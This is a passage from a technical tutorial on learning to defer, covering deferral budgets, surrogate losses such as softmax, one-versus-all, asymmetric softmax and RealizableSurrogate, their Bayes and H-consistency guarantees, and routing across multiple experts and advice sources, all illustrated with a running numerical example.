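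Suppose the expert can take 40 per cent of cases. One kind makes up 30 per cent of cases and has a gain of 0.30, meaning that deferring a case of that kind prevents 0.30 errors on average. Two other kinds make up 20 per cent each and have a gain of 0.28. A rule that must treat all cases of a kind alike can defer the first kind, which prevents 0.09 errors per case overall and leaves a quarter of the expert's capacity unused, or defer the other two, which prevents 0.112. A rule that can randomise can defer the first kind and half of one of the others, which prevents 0.118.

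With randomisation, a designer can use a validation set (data kept back from training) to estimate how likely the model and the expert are to be wrong on each case, then raise the penalty for deferring until the share of deferred cases falls to the budget. That share never rises as the penalty increases, so a simple search finds the right value. Charusaie and Samadi also bound how far such a rule can exceed its budget on new data. The overshoot shrinks roughly as 1/√n with n validation cases, so four times as much data about halves it. Errors in the estimated probabilities add to the overshoot, so a designer with a hard limit should aim slightly below that limit.

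One shortcut is to mark past cases "defer" or "keep" and train a second model to predict the mark. Okati and colleagues fit such a model at the end of training, since for a new case nobody yet knows whether the model or the expert will be right. Charusaie and Samadi prove that these marks can omit information needed to find the best rule. They construct two populations that have the same marks but different best rules. Using one population's best rule on the other raises the loss from at most one third to two thirds. In our example, if we mark a case "defer" when the model was wrong and the expert right, only 38 per cent of C cases get the mark. A second model that predicts the likelier mark would keep all C cases, although deferring them would reduce errors by 0.30 per case.

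### When the price or the probabilities are wrong

If the price is too high, the expert gets no cases. In the example, any price above 0.30 keeps every case with the model and leaves the error rate at 0.25. If the price is too low, more cases arrive than the expert can handle, and the result depends on how the system treats the overflow. Suppose the expert can take one sixth of cases, but the price is zero and the system slightly overestimates the expert on B. It then defers B and C, four times as many cases as the expert can take. If the expert picks from these at random and the rest go back to the model, half the slots go to B cases, where they don't reduce errors, and the error rate is 0.225 instead of 0.20. If the overflow waits in a queue instead, decisions are also delayed.

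With a batch of cases, a designer can rank them by score and send the top ones to the expert, without setting a penalty for deferral. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which studies how to choose language-model answers for review, points out that only the order of the scores then matters, as it does when a certain coverage is required.

The overconfident model described earlier reports confidences of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.82 on A, B and C. With the fee of 0.05, its estimated error on C is 0.18, just below the cost of deferral, so it keeps every case and its loss is 0.25 instead of 0.167. If it has to pick one third of cases for the expert, it still picks C, because the estimated gains are −0.09, −0.15 and 0.03. But the overconfidence reverses the order of A and B by gain. An error that preserves the ranking by confidence can still change the ranking by gain, because the gain is the difference between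 two estimates that aren't distorted in the same way.

Cases may also take different amounts of the expert's time. Deferring a case with a gain of 0.20 that takes five minutes prevents more errors per minute than deferring one with a gain of 0.30 that takes ten. Park and colleagues note that sorting by value per unit of cost is only a rule of thumb when the system can't split cases, because the exact problem again involves fitting items of different sizes into a limited space. The rule does little harm when each case is small compared with the budget, because it can then waste only the small amount of time left at the end.

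### Choosing the costs

Research on deferral commonly sets a = 1 and b = 0, so that only errors count. Mohri and Zhong allow other values but assume that the cost of deferring never exceeds 1, which they say normalisation can ensure. The example exceeds this limit, because a wrong expert answer has a cost of 1.05 including the fee. Dividing the whole loss by 1.05 would change no decision. Dividing only the cost of deferring would lower it by about 5 per cent relative to the model's loss, which could change close decisions but changes none in the example.

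When the "expert" is a larger language model, the cost of consulting it is easier to measure. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, estimate it from the price per token (a short piece of text) and the usual length of the model's answers, or from the average running time. They score each model by the estimated quality of its answer minus λ times its cost, where λ is a constant, and pick the model with the highest score. They use validation data to fit λ to the budget, along with the probability of choosing the cheaper model in a tie. According to the paper, the strategy fails if the quality estimates are inaccurate, whereas cost estimates matter less and are easier to get approximately right.

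Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference*, derive the equivalent rule for a changing set of models: choose the model with the lowest expected error plus λ times its cost. The budget determines the weight λ, which is zero when the budget is unlimited. The exact λ for a particular budget is hard to find because it depends on which sets of models the router will encounter. They suggest varying λ over its whole range and plotting the error against the average cost. As with the error-reject curve, a designer can then choose a point without fixing the trade-off in advance.

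Errors by the model and the expert can also differ in seriousness. A hospital might consider a machine's mistake worse than a doctor's because it is harder to notice and correct. Raghu and colleagues represent this by multiplying the model's errors by a constant. Ranking the eye photographs by the network's uncertainty gave them a group, 35 per cent of the images, on which the network made no errors. Ranking by the predicted difference between doctors and network increased this to 44 per cent. The size of the constant makes no difference for these images. However, they identified the error-free groups by counting errors on the same images, so the network might still misread a new image that ranked equally high.

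The running example has no error-free cases, so the constant matters more. If a model error counts as 1.2 expert errors, deferring B is as good as keeping it, and above 1.2 the expert should take B as well as C. At 3, deferring A is also as good as keeping it. The fee and a can vary more without changing the best choice. With a = 1, deferring only C is best for any fee between 0 and 0.30. With a fee of 0.05, it is best for any a between 0.8 and about 2.7.

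Designers can measure the expert's error rate and time per case, though few will already have these figures. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes a policy for scanned financial documents that accounts for the errors left after human review, the cost of review and a limit on the share of documents reviewed. It lists quantities to record, such as review time, how often reviewers accept a machine error and how often they change a correct answer, but the paper is theoretical and measures none of them. It recommends choosing the threshold on one part of the data and testing it on another, without relaxing it after seeing the test errors. If no threshold meets all the limits, the system should not process documents on its own.

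## How can a classifier and a deferral rule be trained together?

The best deferral rule compares the model's chance of being wrong on a case with the expert's. Neither probability is known in advance, so a designer has to learn both from past cases that record the input, the correct label and the expert's answer. The direct approach would be to minimize the average deferral loss on those cases, but that loss, like the zero-one loss, gives training no slope to follow. Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) note in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* that minimizing it is NP-hard even in simple settings.

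### Why separate training can fail

One way around this is to train two models separately. One is a classifier trained without regard to the expert, and the other predicts the probability that the expert will be right. The system defers whenever that probability is higher than the classifier's confidence. If both models can represent any function and have enough data, their estimates approach the true probabilities and the system reaches the best rule.

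With a limited model class, the classifier may use its capacity on cases that the expert will take anyway. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with a linear classifier and a population of two groups. The expert is always right on the larger group. Part of that group needs a curved boundary, and in another part the input doesn't determine the label, so the expert relies on extra information. In the smaller group, a straight line is the best possible boundary. A linear classifier trained on everyone compromises between the groups and probably fails to separate the labels in either. The best system defers the larger group and fits the classifier to the smaller group alone.

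In a simplified version, suppose each message has a feature x, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a second feature that gives its group. In the larger group, which has 60 per cent of messages, the correct label is "flag" when x is below 0. In the smaller group, it is "flag" when x is above 0. The expert is always right on the larger group and right half the time on the smaller one.

A linear classifier has to use x in the same direction for both groups. The most accurate one labels the larger group correctly and gives every message in the smaller group the same label, for an error rate of 0.20. If that label is "flag", the best deferral rule for this classifier hands over the smaller group's messages with x below 0, where the classifier is always wrong. The expert gets half of those right, which leaves an error rate of 0.10. But if the classifier fits the smaller group and the expert takes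 the larger one, the system makes no errors. This second classifier has an error rate of 0.30 on its own, so a designer who trained only for accuracy would never choose it.

### Deferral as an extra class

Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier and the deferral rule together by treating deferral as an extra label. With K ordinary labels, the model produces K + 1 scores for each input, so an existing network needs only one more output. If deferral scores highest, the case goes to the expert. Otherwise, the model answers with the highest-scoring label.

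Next, we give each action a cost on each training case. In ordinary classification, every label except the correct one has a cost of 1. Here, deferring also has zero cost if the expert was right, so a case can have two zero-cost actions. Learning with a separate cost for each action is called cost-sensitive learning, and it aims to pick the action with the lowest expected cost. To turn costs into training targets, we weight each action by the highest cost on that case minus the action's own cost, so better actions get larger weights.

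| | Correct label | Any other label | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert right: cost | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Expert right: weight | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Expert wrong: cost | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Expert wrong: weight | 1 | 0 | 0 |

So each case appears in training once with its correct label and, if the expert was right, a second time with the label "defer".

To get a smooth loss, we convert the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The softmax function does this by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Write s_y for the share of the correct label and s_d for the share of deferral. The loss on one case is

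−log s_y − [m = y] · log s_d,

where m is the expert's answer and the bracket is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. When the expert was wrong, this is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. When the expert was right, the two terms compete for the same total, and the loss is lowest when each share is one half.

The loss is convex in the scores, so for a given input every local minimum is a global one, though the loss need not be convex in a neural network's weights. With logarithms to base 2, it is also at least as high as the deferral loss without a fee. Whenever the system makes a mistake, some other action has at least as high a share as the correct label, so the correct label's share is at most one half and its term in the loss is at least 1.

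### Why the loss leads to the best rule

A surrogate loss is Bayes consistent if minimizing its average over all functions of the input also minimizes the average deferral loss. Because an unrestricted function can treat each input separately, we can prove consistency one input at a time.

Take an input x with class probabilities p_1 to p_K, and write q for the expert's accuracy on it, which is 1 − e(x). Averaged over the possible labels and expert answers, the loss is

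−p_1 log s_1 − … − p_K log s_K − q log s_d.

The class probabilities add up to 1, so the weights add up to 1 + q. If we divide the expression by 1 + q, the weights become a probability distribution over the K + 1 actions, and the expression becomes the cross-entropy between that distribution and the shares. Cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions are equal. The best shares are therefore

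s_k = p_k / (1 + q) for each label, and s_d = q / (1 + q).

The denominator is the same for every action, so the action with the largest numerator has the largest share. The system defers when q is larger than the highest class probability and otherwise gives the most likely label. This is the best rule when consulting the expert carries no penalty. Mozannar and Sontag reach the same result by setting the derivatives of the average loss to zero.

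With the fee set to zero, the running example has these optimal shares:

| Kind of case | Top label | Other label | Defer | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.026 | 0.474 | Answer |
| B | 0.429 | 0.143 | 0.429 | Tie |
| C | 0.297 | 0.243 | 0.459 | Defer |

An earlier loss fails this test. Mozannar and Sontag extended the approach of Madras and colleagues to any number of labels by weighting the classifier's cross-entropy and the expert's error by the system's probability of choosing each. Minimizing this loss produces a system that defers when the expert's conditional error is below the entropy of the class probabilities, rather than below the model's conditional error. On A, the entropy is 0.20, the expert's conditional error is 0.10 and the model's is 0.05, so the system would defer A although the model is better at it. In this example it would defer every case.

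In practice, their implementation had the opposite problem. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts who were perfect on some of the ten classes and guessed on the others. The system almost never deferred unless the expert was perfect on at least eight classes. The classifier's loss on the training images fell towards zero while the expert's stayed constant, so the classifier always appeared to have the lower loss.

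The consistent loss did better than separate training in the same tests, although the gap was small when data was plentiful. With an expert who knew five classes, the system reached 93.4 per cent accuracy, against 92.5 per cent for separate training. With only 2,000 training images, the figures were 70.1 and 62.3 per cent. Mozannar and Sontag attribute part of this difference to training one network instead of two. On a hate-speech task, the two methods performed about equally well.

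The loss uses only one fact about the expert, whether their answer was right. Mozannar and Sontag relied on this in an experiment where 5,000 images had human answers and another 50,000 had just the correct labels. They trained a small model to predict human errors, filled in the missing entries with its predictions, and then trained the system on all the images. It reached 96.3 per cent accuracy, against 95.1 per cent for separate training. Any systematic mistake in the error predictor passes into the deferral rule.

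### Adding the fee

For other deferral costs, the weight on the deferral term becomes 1 minus the cost. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* limits the cost to 1, but in the running example a wrong expert answer costs 1.05, including the fee. The weight is then −0.05 when the expert is wrong, so a flexible model could lower its training loss without limit by pushing the deferral share towards zero on those cases.

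Subtracting every cost from 1.05 instead of 1 prevents this. No weight is then negative, and every action's average weight rises by the same 0.05, so the best action doesn't change. On a B case, the top label has an average weight of 0.80 and deferral has 0.75, so the tie in the table disappears and the model correctly keeps B.

### Why the deferral share is not the expert's accuracy

The deferral share in the table is higher on A, which the model should keep, than on C, which it should defer. The share is also below one half everywhere, though the expert is right at least three quarters of the time. It equals q / (1 + q), so to recover the accuracy we calculate

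q = s_d / (1 − s_d).

On A this is 0.474 / 0.526 = 0.90, and on C it is 0.459 / 0.541 = 0.85. Dividing each label's share by 1 − s_d also recovers the class probabilities.

A system that only chooses between answering and deferring can skip this conversion, because it only needs to know which share is largest. The conversion matters when the designer wants to change the fee after training, tell users how reliable the expert is, or allocate a limited number of reviews. For example, Mozannar and Sontag ranked chest X-rays for review by the deferral score minus the top label's score. At the optimum, this difference is the logarithm of q / p_max, so it ranks cases by that ratio rather than by the gain, q − p_max. Suppose the expert's accuracy is 0.95 and the model's is 0.60 on case A, and 0.82 and 0.50 on case B. Case A has the larger gain (0.35 against 0.32), but the expert would review case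 B first because it has the larger ratio (1.64 against 1.58).

Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, point out that the conversion formula gives an impossible accuracy above 1 whenever the deferral share exceeds one half. The optimal share never exceeds one half, because q is at most 1, but the softmax function allows a trained network to output a larger one. Near the optimum, the conversion also multiplies a small error in the share by about (1 + q)², which is about 3.6 on A. If a network outputs a deferral share of 0.52 on A instead of 0.474, the expert's estimated accuracy is 1.08.

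Verma and Nalisnick tested how often this happens on CIFAR-10, with a simulated expert who was right 75 per cent of the time on five classes and 20 per cent on the others. The converted value was above 1 for 39.4 per cent of the test images. Capping those values at 1 makes them valid probabilities, but they are still too confident. After capping, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the stated probability and how often the expert is right, was 7.6 per cent.

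The raw share was a much worse estimate of the expert's accuracy than the converted value. In another test, with an expert who was perfect on seven classes, the raw share had a calibration error of about 37 per cent, against 3.3 per cent for the converted value. This is unsurprising, since the optimal share for a perfect expert is only one half.

None of this contradicts the consistency proof, which says where the minimum is and doesn't promise that training gets there.

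### A separate yes-or-no question for each action

Verma and Nalisnick replace the shared total with K + 1 separate two-way problems. For each label, the model estimates whether it is the correct one. For deferral, it estimates whether the expert is right. Each score g passes through the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), which always gives a number between 0 and 1. Write σ_k for the result for label k and σ_d for the result for deferral. The one-versus-all loss on a case is

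−log σ_y − (sum over the wrong labels of log(1 − σ_k)) − [m = y] · log σ_d − [m ≠ y] · log(1 − σ_d).

Each part of the loss is an ordinary two-class cross-entropy, so with unrestricted functions, minimizing it makes each output equal the true probability. For a C case, the outputs are 0.55, 0.45 and 0.85, which need no conversion. The logistic function rises with the score, so the action most likely to be right has the highest score, and the loss is Bayes-consistent. Verma and Nalisnick prove this for a wider set of two-class losses using error-correcting output codes, a general way of reducing a many-class problem to several two-class ones.

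On the CIFAR-10 test above, the new loss lowered the calibration error from 7.6 to 3.0 per cent. Another test used 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, with a second network in place of the doctor. The predicted distribution of the expert's errors was about 8 units from the true one, compared with 27 for the softmax loss. Across three tasks, the new loss's accuracy was at least competitive with that of the best alternative.

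The disadvantage is that the label outputs no longer have to add up to 1. Two labels can have outputs of 0.7 and 0.6, which can't both be true class probabilities. Verma and Nalisnick therefore use only the highest output as a probability. They also warn that one-versus-all classifiers may perform poorly when data is scarce or some classes are much rarer than others.

### Keeping the softmax for the labels

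Cao and colleagues trace the impossible accuracies to the loss's symmetry, not to the softmax function itself. A symmetric loss treats all K + 1 actions alike, so swapping two scores only swaps their losses. But the class probabilities must add up to 1, whereas the expert's accuracy is a separate number that can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Cao and colleagues prove that any consistent loss built from a symmetric one in the way described above gives an unbounded estimate of the expert's accuracy, and that any bounded estimate is only a modified version of the unbounded one, such as one that lowers values above 1 to 1.

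Their asymmetric softmax treats deferral differently from the labels. The label probabilities come from a softmax over the K labels only. For the expert's accuracy, let T be e raised to the top label's score, R the sum of the same quantity over the remaining labels, and D the same quantity for deferral. The estimate is

D / (D + R).

The expert's estimated accuracy lies between 0 and 1. Its denominator leaves out T so that the formula matches the one for the top label's probability, T / (T + R), with D in place of T. This estimate is therefore higher than the model's estimated accuracy exactly when D is higher than T, so taking the highest score remains the right decision.

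On a C case, for example, we can set the labels' values to T = 0.55 and R = 0.45. An accuracy of 0.85 then requires D = 2.55, because 2.55 / (2.55 + 0.45) = 0.85. D is larger than T, so the case goes to the expert. On an A case, where R is 0.05, D is 0.45 and T is 0.95, so D is smaller and the model answers.

The training loss adds ordinary cross-entropy on the labels to a two-class cross-entropy on whether the expert was right. Cao and colleagues prove that this surrogate loss is Bayes-consistent and recovers both the class probabilities and the probability that the expert is right. They also show that the excess deferral loss is at most the square root of twice the excess surrogate loss, and that the same bound holds for the classifier's excess error on all cases, including those it would defer. A designer might want the bound on the classifier's error for times when the expert is unavailable.

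They compared the losses on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, using an expert who was right 75 per cent of the time on 60 classes and guessed on the rest. All figures are percentages.

| Loss | Error | Coverage | Calibration error for the expert | Error if at most 10% of cases can be deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 24.1 | 60.3 | 18.7 | 42.3 |
| One-versus-all | 22.8 | 79.8 | 6.1 | 27.2 |
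| Asymmetric softmax | 22.5 | 92.6 | 5.6 | 22.5 |

Cao and colleagues count the higher coverage as an advantage. The loss they minimise has no added penalty for deferring, so higher coverage does not in itself reduce it, but the last column shows why coverage can matter. The classifier trained with the original softmax loss did badly on the deferred images when most of them had to go back to it. With a stronger expert, right 94 per cent of the time on the same 60 classes, the original loss had a slightly lower error, 18.7 against 19.3 per cent, but the difference was within the noise of five trials. On images labelled by real people, the asymmetric version had an error of 12.6 per cent, against 15.1 for the original and 14.2 for one-versus-all.

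### Re-weighting cases that the expert gets right

Mozannar and Sontag also propose a parameter α, which multiplies the label term when the expert was right:

−(α · [m = y] + [m ≠ y]) · log s_y − [m = y] · log s_d.

With α = 1, this is the original loss. A lower α puts less weight on the classifier's errors in cases that the expert can handle, which is what the two-group example requires. At α = 0, the label term counts only the cases that the expert got wrong.

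The loss is not consistent when α differs from 1. On each kind of case in the running example, the expert's accuracy doesn't depend on which label is correct, so the average weight on label k is p_k · (1 − q + αq), while the weight on deferral is still q. With no fee and α = 0.5, the top label on A has a weight of 0.95 × 0.55 = 0.52, against 0.90 for deferral, so the system defers A. It also defers B and C, which raises the error rate from 0.150 to 0.167. The system defers A whenever α is below about 0.94 and keeps C with the model whenever α is above about 1.64.

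However, Mozannar and Sontag found that an inconsistent setting can work much better when the model is limited. They simulated the two-group problem 200 times, with random group sizes, ten features and a linear model. The expert used the best straight boundary for one group. With α = 0, accuracy was 6.4 percentage points higher than with separate training (95 per cent interval 3.7 to 9.1) and matched that of a system that knew which group each case belonged to. With α at 0.5 or 1, the loss did no better than separate training, because it still trained the classifier to fit labels in the group that the expert could handle. Bayes consistency concerns unrestricted functions, so it did not ensure good results for a linear model.

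Designers can choose α on validation data. Mozannar and Sontag suggest training with α = 1 on most of the data, then fine-tuning on the rest with each candidate value. For each value, they also adjust how far the deferral score must exceed the top label's score before the system defers. This can undo some of the damage. In the running example with α = 0.5, the deferral share is 1.72 times the top label's share on A, 1.60 times on B and 2.69 times on C. If the system defers only when this ratio is above 2, it again defers only C. But the right threshold depends on the data, and a single threshold may not restore the best rule in every problem.

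### More than one expert

With J experts, the model has K + J actions, one for each label and one for each expert. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, give a general recipe for the loss. Let c_j be the cost of deferring a case to expert j, which can include a fee and must lie between 0 and 1. Up to a constant that the model can't influence, the deferral loss equals

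[action ≠ y] + Σ_j (1 − c_j) · [action ≠ expert j].

To check this, suppose the system picks expert 1. The loss is then 1 from the first term plus 1 − c_j for every other expert, which is 1 − c_1 less than the sum of all the terms. Picking a wrong label gives the full sum, and picking the right one reduces it by 1. In every case the reduction is 1 minus the true cost, as it should be.

Each bracket is now an ordinary classification error, with one particular action as the correct answer. Replacing each with the same smooth classification loss ℓ gives the surrogate

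ℓ(y) + Σ_j (1 − c_j) · ℓ(expert j).

When ℓ is cross-entropy and there is a single expert, the surrogate is Mozannar and Sontag's loss. Mao and colleagues prove that if ℓ has an H-consistency bound for ordinary classification, then the surrogate has one for deferral. Such a bound is a guarantee specific to the model class, and here it also makes the surrogate Bayes-consistent.

When only errors count, expert j's optimal share is its accuracy divided by 1 plus the sum of all the experts' accuracies. If a second expert is right on 70 per cent of C cases, the shares are 0.216 and 0.176 for the two labels, 0.333 for the original expert and 0.275 for the new one, so the case still goes to the original expert. Dividing an expert's share by the labels' combined share, 0.392, recovers its accuracy. Each added expert reduces this combined share. With ten experts of accuracy 0.85, the top label's share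 on a C case would be only 0.06, although the order of the actions would still be correct.

### Choosing what the expert sees

All of these methods take the expert's information as given. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lets the system choose both an expert and a source of advice for that expert, such as a retrieved document or extra details about a transaction. The system makes both choices before seeing the advice and pays a fee for each. For each expert, the best rule finds the source with the lowest expected total cost, counting no advice as an option. It then picks the expert for whom that cost is lowest.

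Advice can change which expert is best. Suppose that on C messages the moderator has an error of 0.15 and a fee of 0.05, as before, and a language model has an error of 0.30 and a fee of 0.01. Without advice, the moderator has the lower total error plus fee, at 0.20 against 0.31. If a news report about the event behind the message adds a fee of 0.04 and lowers both errors to 0.05, the total becomes 0.14 for the moderator and 0.10 for the language model, so the message should go to the language model.

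A natural way to train such a system is to multiply a smooth loss for the choice of expert by a smooth loss for the choice of advice. Montreuil and colleagues show that this can select the wrong expert even with unlimited data. In their example, one expert has a true loss of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and another has a true loss of 0.20 either way. The first is better because the system can decline the advice. But with exponential smooth losses, the lowest value that training can reach for an expert is twice the square root of the product of its true losses with and without advice. This is 0.60 for the first expert and 0.40 for the second, so the system picks the second. The first expert is penalized for its high loss with advice, even though the system would never use that advice.

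Treating every pair of expert and source as a single action restores consistency. The cross-entropy loss then works as before, with each pair weighted by a fixed upper bound on the costs minus its own cost. But buying every source for every training case may be too expensive. If the designer buys each source for a random half of the cases, counting those cases twice keeps the average correct but adds noise. Suppose an action never makes an error and costs 0.10 in fees, and the upper bound is 1.20. With 100 cases, the standard error of its estimated cost is 0.11, which is more than the cost itself. All of this error comes from chance variation in the number of purchases.

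To reduce this noise, Montreuil and colleagues use the experts' answers without advice, which are available for every training case. They pick one expert answering without advice as a reference and learn how often it fails, and how often each action fails when the reference succeeds and when it fails. If the reference fails on 20 per cent of cases, and an action fails on 10 per cent of the cases where the reference succeeds and 60 per cent of those where it fails, the action's overall error is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. The system adds each action's fees to its estimated error and picks the action with the lowest total. Cases without purchased advice still improve the estimate of the reference's failure rate.

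They tested the method on two tasks, one of which involved retrieving documents to check factual claims. When it could learn from every source on every training case, it had the lowest average loss at every fee they tried. With a fixed budget for buying advice, training on a subset of the sources beat full training at most budget levels. They measured these losses on development data, which they also used to choose the reference expert, so results on new data could be somewhat worse.

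## What do the guarantees promise for limited models and finite data?

Bayes consistency guarantees nothing when training is limited to one class of models, such as linear models or networks of a fixed size, as Mozannar and Sontag's two-group simulation illustrated. Realizable consistency and H-consistency bounds are guarantees that take the model class into account.

A task is realizable for a class if some system in the class has zero deferral loss, meaning the model is right on every case it keeps and the expert is right on every case it receives. A surrogate loss is realizable consistent if, on every such task, minimising it within the class gives a system with zero deferral loss.

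### A consistent loss that misses a perfect system

In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) proved that the softmax loss is not realizable consistent. Here is a slight variation on their counterexample, using forum messages with three possible labels.

| Group | Share of messages | Correct label | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/8 | spam | always right |
| 2 | 1/4 | abuse | always wrong |
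| 3 | 1/8 | spam | always wrong |
| 4 | 1/4 | fine | always wrong |

The model has one score for each label and one for deferral. Each score can take any value on one group that the designer chooses and is zero on the others. This class contains a perfect system, which raises the deferral score on group 1, "abuse" on group 2, "spam" on group 3 and "fine" on group 4.

The expert is right on group 1, so the softmax loss there is −log s_y − log s_d, where s_y is the share of the correct label and s_d the share of deferral. The perfect system raises only the deferral score on this group. As that score grows, the share of the correct label, "spam", falls towards zero and −log s_y grows without limit. The deferral score that minimizes the loss gives deferral a share of one half and "spam" one sixth, for a loss of 2.48 on each group 1 message. This contributes 0.93 to the average loss over all messages,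 and the other groups add almost nothing.

Suppose the model raises the "spam" score on group 1 instead of group 3. On group 1, "spam" and deferral each get a share of one half, and the loss falls to 1.39 per message, which contributes 0.52 to the average over all messages. On group 3 all four scores are zero, so "spam" has a share of one quarter, which adds 0.17. The average loss is therefore 0.69, lower than the perfect system can reach. But the new system has no basis for labelling group 3. If it guesses among the three labels, it is wrong on two thirds of that group, or 8.3 per cent of all messages, and more data doesn't help.

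The softmax loss penalises the model for failing to predict the label of a message even when the expert will handle it. Group 1 is three times as common as group 3, so the model uses its one "spam" score on group 1, where it isn't needed.

### Dropping the penalty on deferred cases

Mozannar and colleagues propose a loss called RealizableSurrogate, which puts both shares inside one logarithm:

−2 log(s_y + [m = y] · s_d).

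When the expert is wrong, this loss is twice the ordinary cross-entropy. When the expert is right, only the sum of the two shares matters, so the model can defer without learning the label. In the example, the perfect system's loss approaches zero as its scores grow, but group 3 keeps the other system's loss from falling below 0.35.

The proof of realizable consistency has two steps:

- With logarithms to base 2, the loss is never below the deferral loss. Suppose the expert is right but the model keeps the case and gives a wrong label. That label has at least as large a share as the correct label and as deferral, so those two together have at most two thirds. The loss is then at least 1.17, and the true loss is 1. The other kinds of error give a loss of at least 2.
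- If a perfect system exists, multiplying all its scores by a large number sends its loss to zero. The minimum is therefore zero, and by the first step a system that reaches it makes no errors.

The second step requires that multiplying a model's scores by any constant gives another model in the same class. Linear models and common neural networks meet this condition unless the designer limits the size of their weights.

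But few real tasks are realizable. In the running example, the model and the expert are both wrong on the same 4.5 per cent of cases, so no system has zero loss. A consultation fee also rules out zero loss for any system that defers, because each deferral adds to the loss.

Finding the minimum can also be hard. Mozannar and colleagues proved that, even when a perfect pair of linear rules exists, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding a linear pair with an error rate below one half by any fixed margin, unless NP = RP, which most computer scientists doubt. Ordinary linear classification is easy when a perfect classifier exists. But if the expert always answers "leave", the system flags a message only when the model both keeps it and labels it "flag". Training then has to find two linear boundaries at once, which earlier work had shown to be hard.

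So a loss that is convex in all scores together can't have this guarantee for linear models, since training could then find the minimum efficiently. RealizableSurrogate is convex in each score separately but not jointly, yet gradient descent reached zero training error in the paper's realizable linear tests. For small linear problems, Mozannar and colleagues also minimise the number of training errors exactly, using integer programming with two yes-or-no variables per training case, but the running time grows quickly with the size of the training set.

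### Adding Bayes consistency

Mozannar and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove that RealizableSurrogate is Bayes consistent. In 2024, Mao, Mohri and Zhong derived a family of losses that includes it. Write c for the cost of deferring a particular case, between 0 and 1. The deferral loss is equal to

c · [action ≠ y] + (1 − c) · [action is neither y nor deferral].

The loss is 0 for a correct label because both brackets are zero, c for deferral, and c + (1 − c) = 1 for a wrong label. The smoothed version replaces the brackets with Ψ(s_y) and Ψ(s_y + s_d), where Ψ falls to zero as its argument approaches 1. If only errors count and Ψ is minus the logarithm, this gives RealizableSurrogate, up to the factor of 2. Every loss in the family is realizable consistent under mild conditions on Ψ.

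They also proved that the logarithmic version is Bayes consistent when the cost is the expert's error. But in their set-up the expert's answer is a fixed function of the input. Such an expert can never beat the Bayes-optimal classifier, because its answer is at most as likely to be right as the most likely label. This excludes the running example, where the reason to defer is that the expert knows things the input omits.

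The logarithmic loss can fail when the expert has information of their own. Suppose the expert is right on 65 per cent of C messages, whichever label is correct, and charges no fee. The model is right on 55 per cent, so it should defer. The shares that minimise the loss are 0.397 for the top label, 0.306 for the other label and 0.297 for deferral. The top label has the largest share, so the system answers, and it is wrong 45 per cent of the time instead of 35. It starts to defer C only when the expert's accuracy exceeds about 68 per cent. In the running example the expert's accuracy on C is 85 per cent, so the system still defers. Mao, Mohri and Zhong acknowledge that the logarithmic version cannot be shown to be Bayes consistent for general costs, which include this case.

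The version with Ψ(t) = 1 − t does not have this problem. The loss simplifies to

1 − s_y − (1 − c) · s_d.

This is the expected deferral loss of a system that draws its action at random according to the shares. Its average over labels and expert answers is lowest when the whole share goes to the action with the lowest expected loss. On C, with the fee, the top label is right with probability 0.55 and deferral is worth 1 − 0.20 = 0.80, so the whole share goes to deferral. Mao, Mohri and Zhong prove that this version is realizable consistent and Bayes consistent for any cost between 0 and 1.

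Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended the family to several experts. If only errors count and R experts are right on a case, the loss is

(1 − R) · Ψ(s_y) + Σ Ψ(s_y + s_j),

where the sum runs over the experts who are right. With two right experts, Ψ(s_y) has a weight of −1. If Ψ were minus the logarithm, a model could lower its loss without limit by pushing s_y towards zero. The theorem therefore requires that Ψ rise only to 1 as its argument falls to zero. With Ψ(t) = 1 − t, the loss is again the error rate of a system that picks its action at random, and Mao and colleagues prove both kinds of consistency for it.

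### What an H-consistency bound adds

Training stops short of the surrogate's minimum, so a designer would like to know how much deferral loss remains at that point. An H-consistency bound answers this for a model class H:

excess deferral loss + G_def ≤ Γ(excess surrogate loss + G_sur).

Each excess is the model's expected loss minus the lowest expected loss in H. Γ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. For the logarithmic loss in the 2024 paper by Mao, Mohri and Zhong, with an expert determined by the input, Γ(t) = √(2t). For the linear loss with K labels, Γ(t) = (K + 1)t for any deferral cost. If we ignore the two G terms, guaranteeing an excess deferral loss of at most 0.01 with ten labels requires an excess surrogate loss below 0.00005 for the logarithmic loss and 0.0009 for the linear loss. The two surrogates are on different scales, so these figures don't show which target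 is easier to reach.

G_def and G_sur are minimizability gaps. Each is the lowest average loss that a single function in H can reach, minus the average of the lowest losses that H can reach on each input separately. If H contains every function, the gap is zero because one function can reach the lowest loss on every input, and the bound then implies Bayes consistency.

In the four-group example, the deferral gap is zero because the perfect system makes no errors, but the softmax loss has a gap of 0.17. Choosing the best function for each group separately gives an average loss of 0.52, all from group 1, while a single function in the class can at best approach 0.69. The 0.17 gap stays in the bound even when the excess surrogate loss is zero, so a system can minimise the softmax loss, satisfy its H-consistency bound and still make errors that another system in the class avoids.

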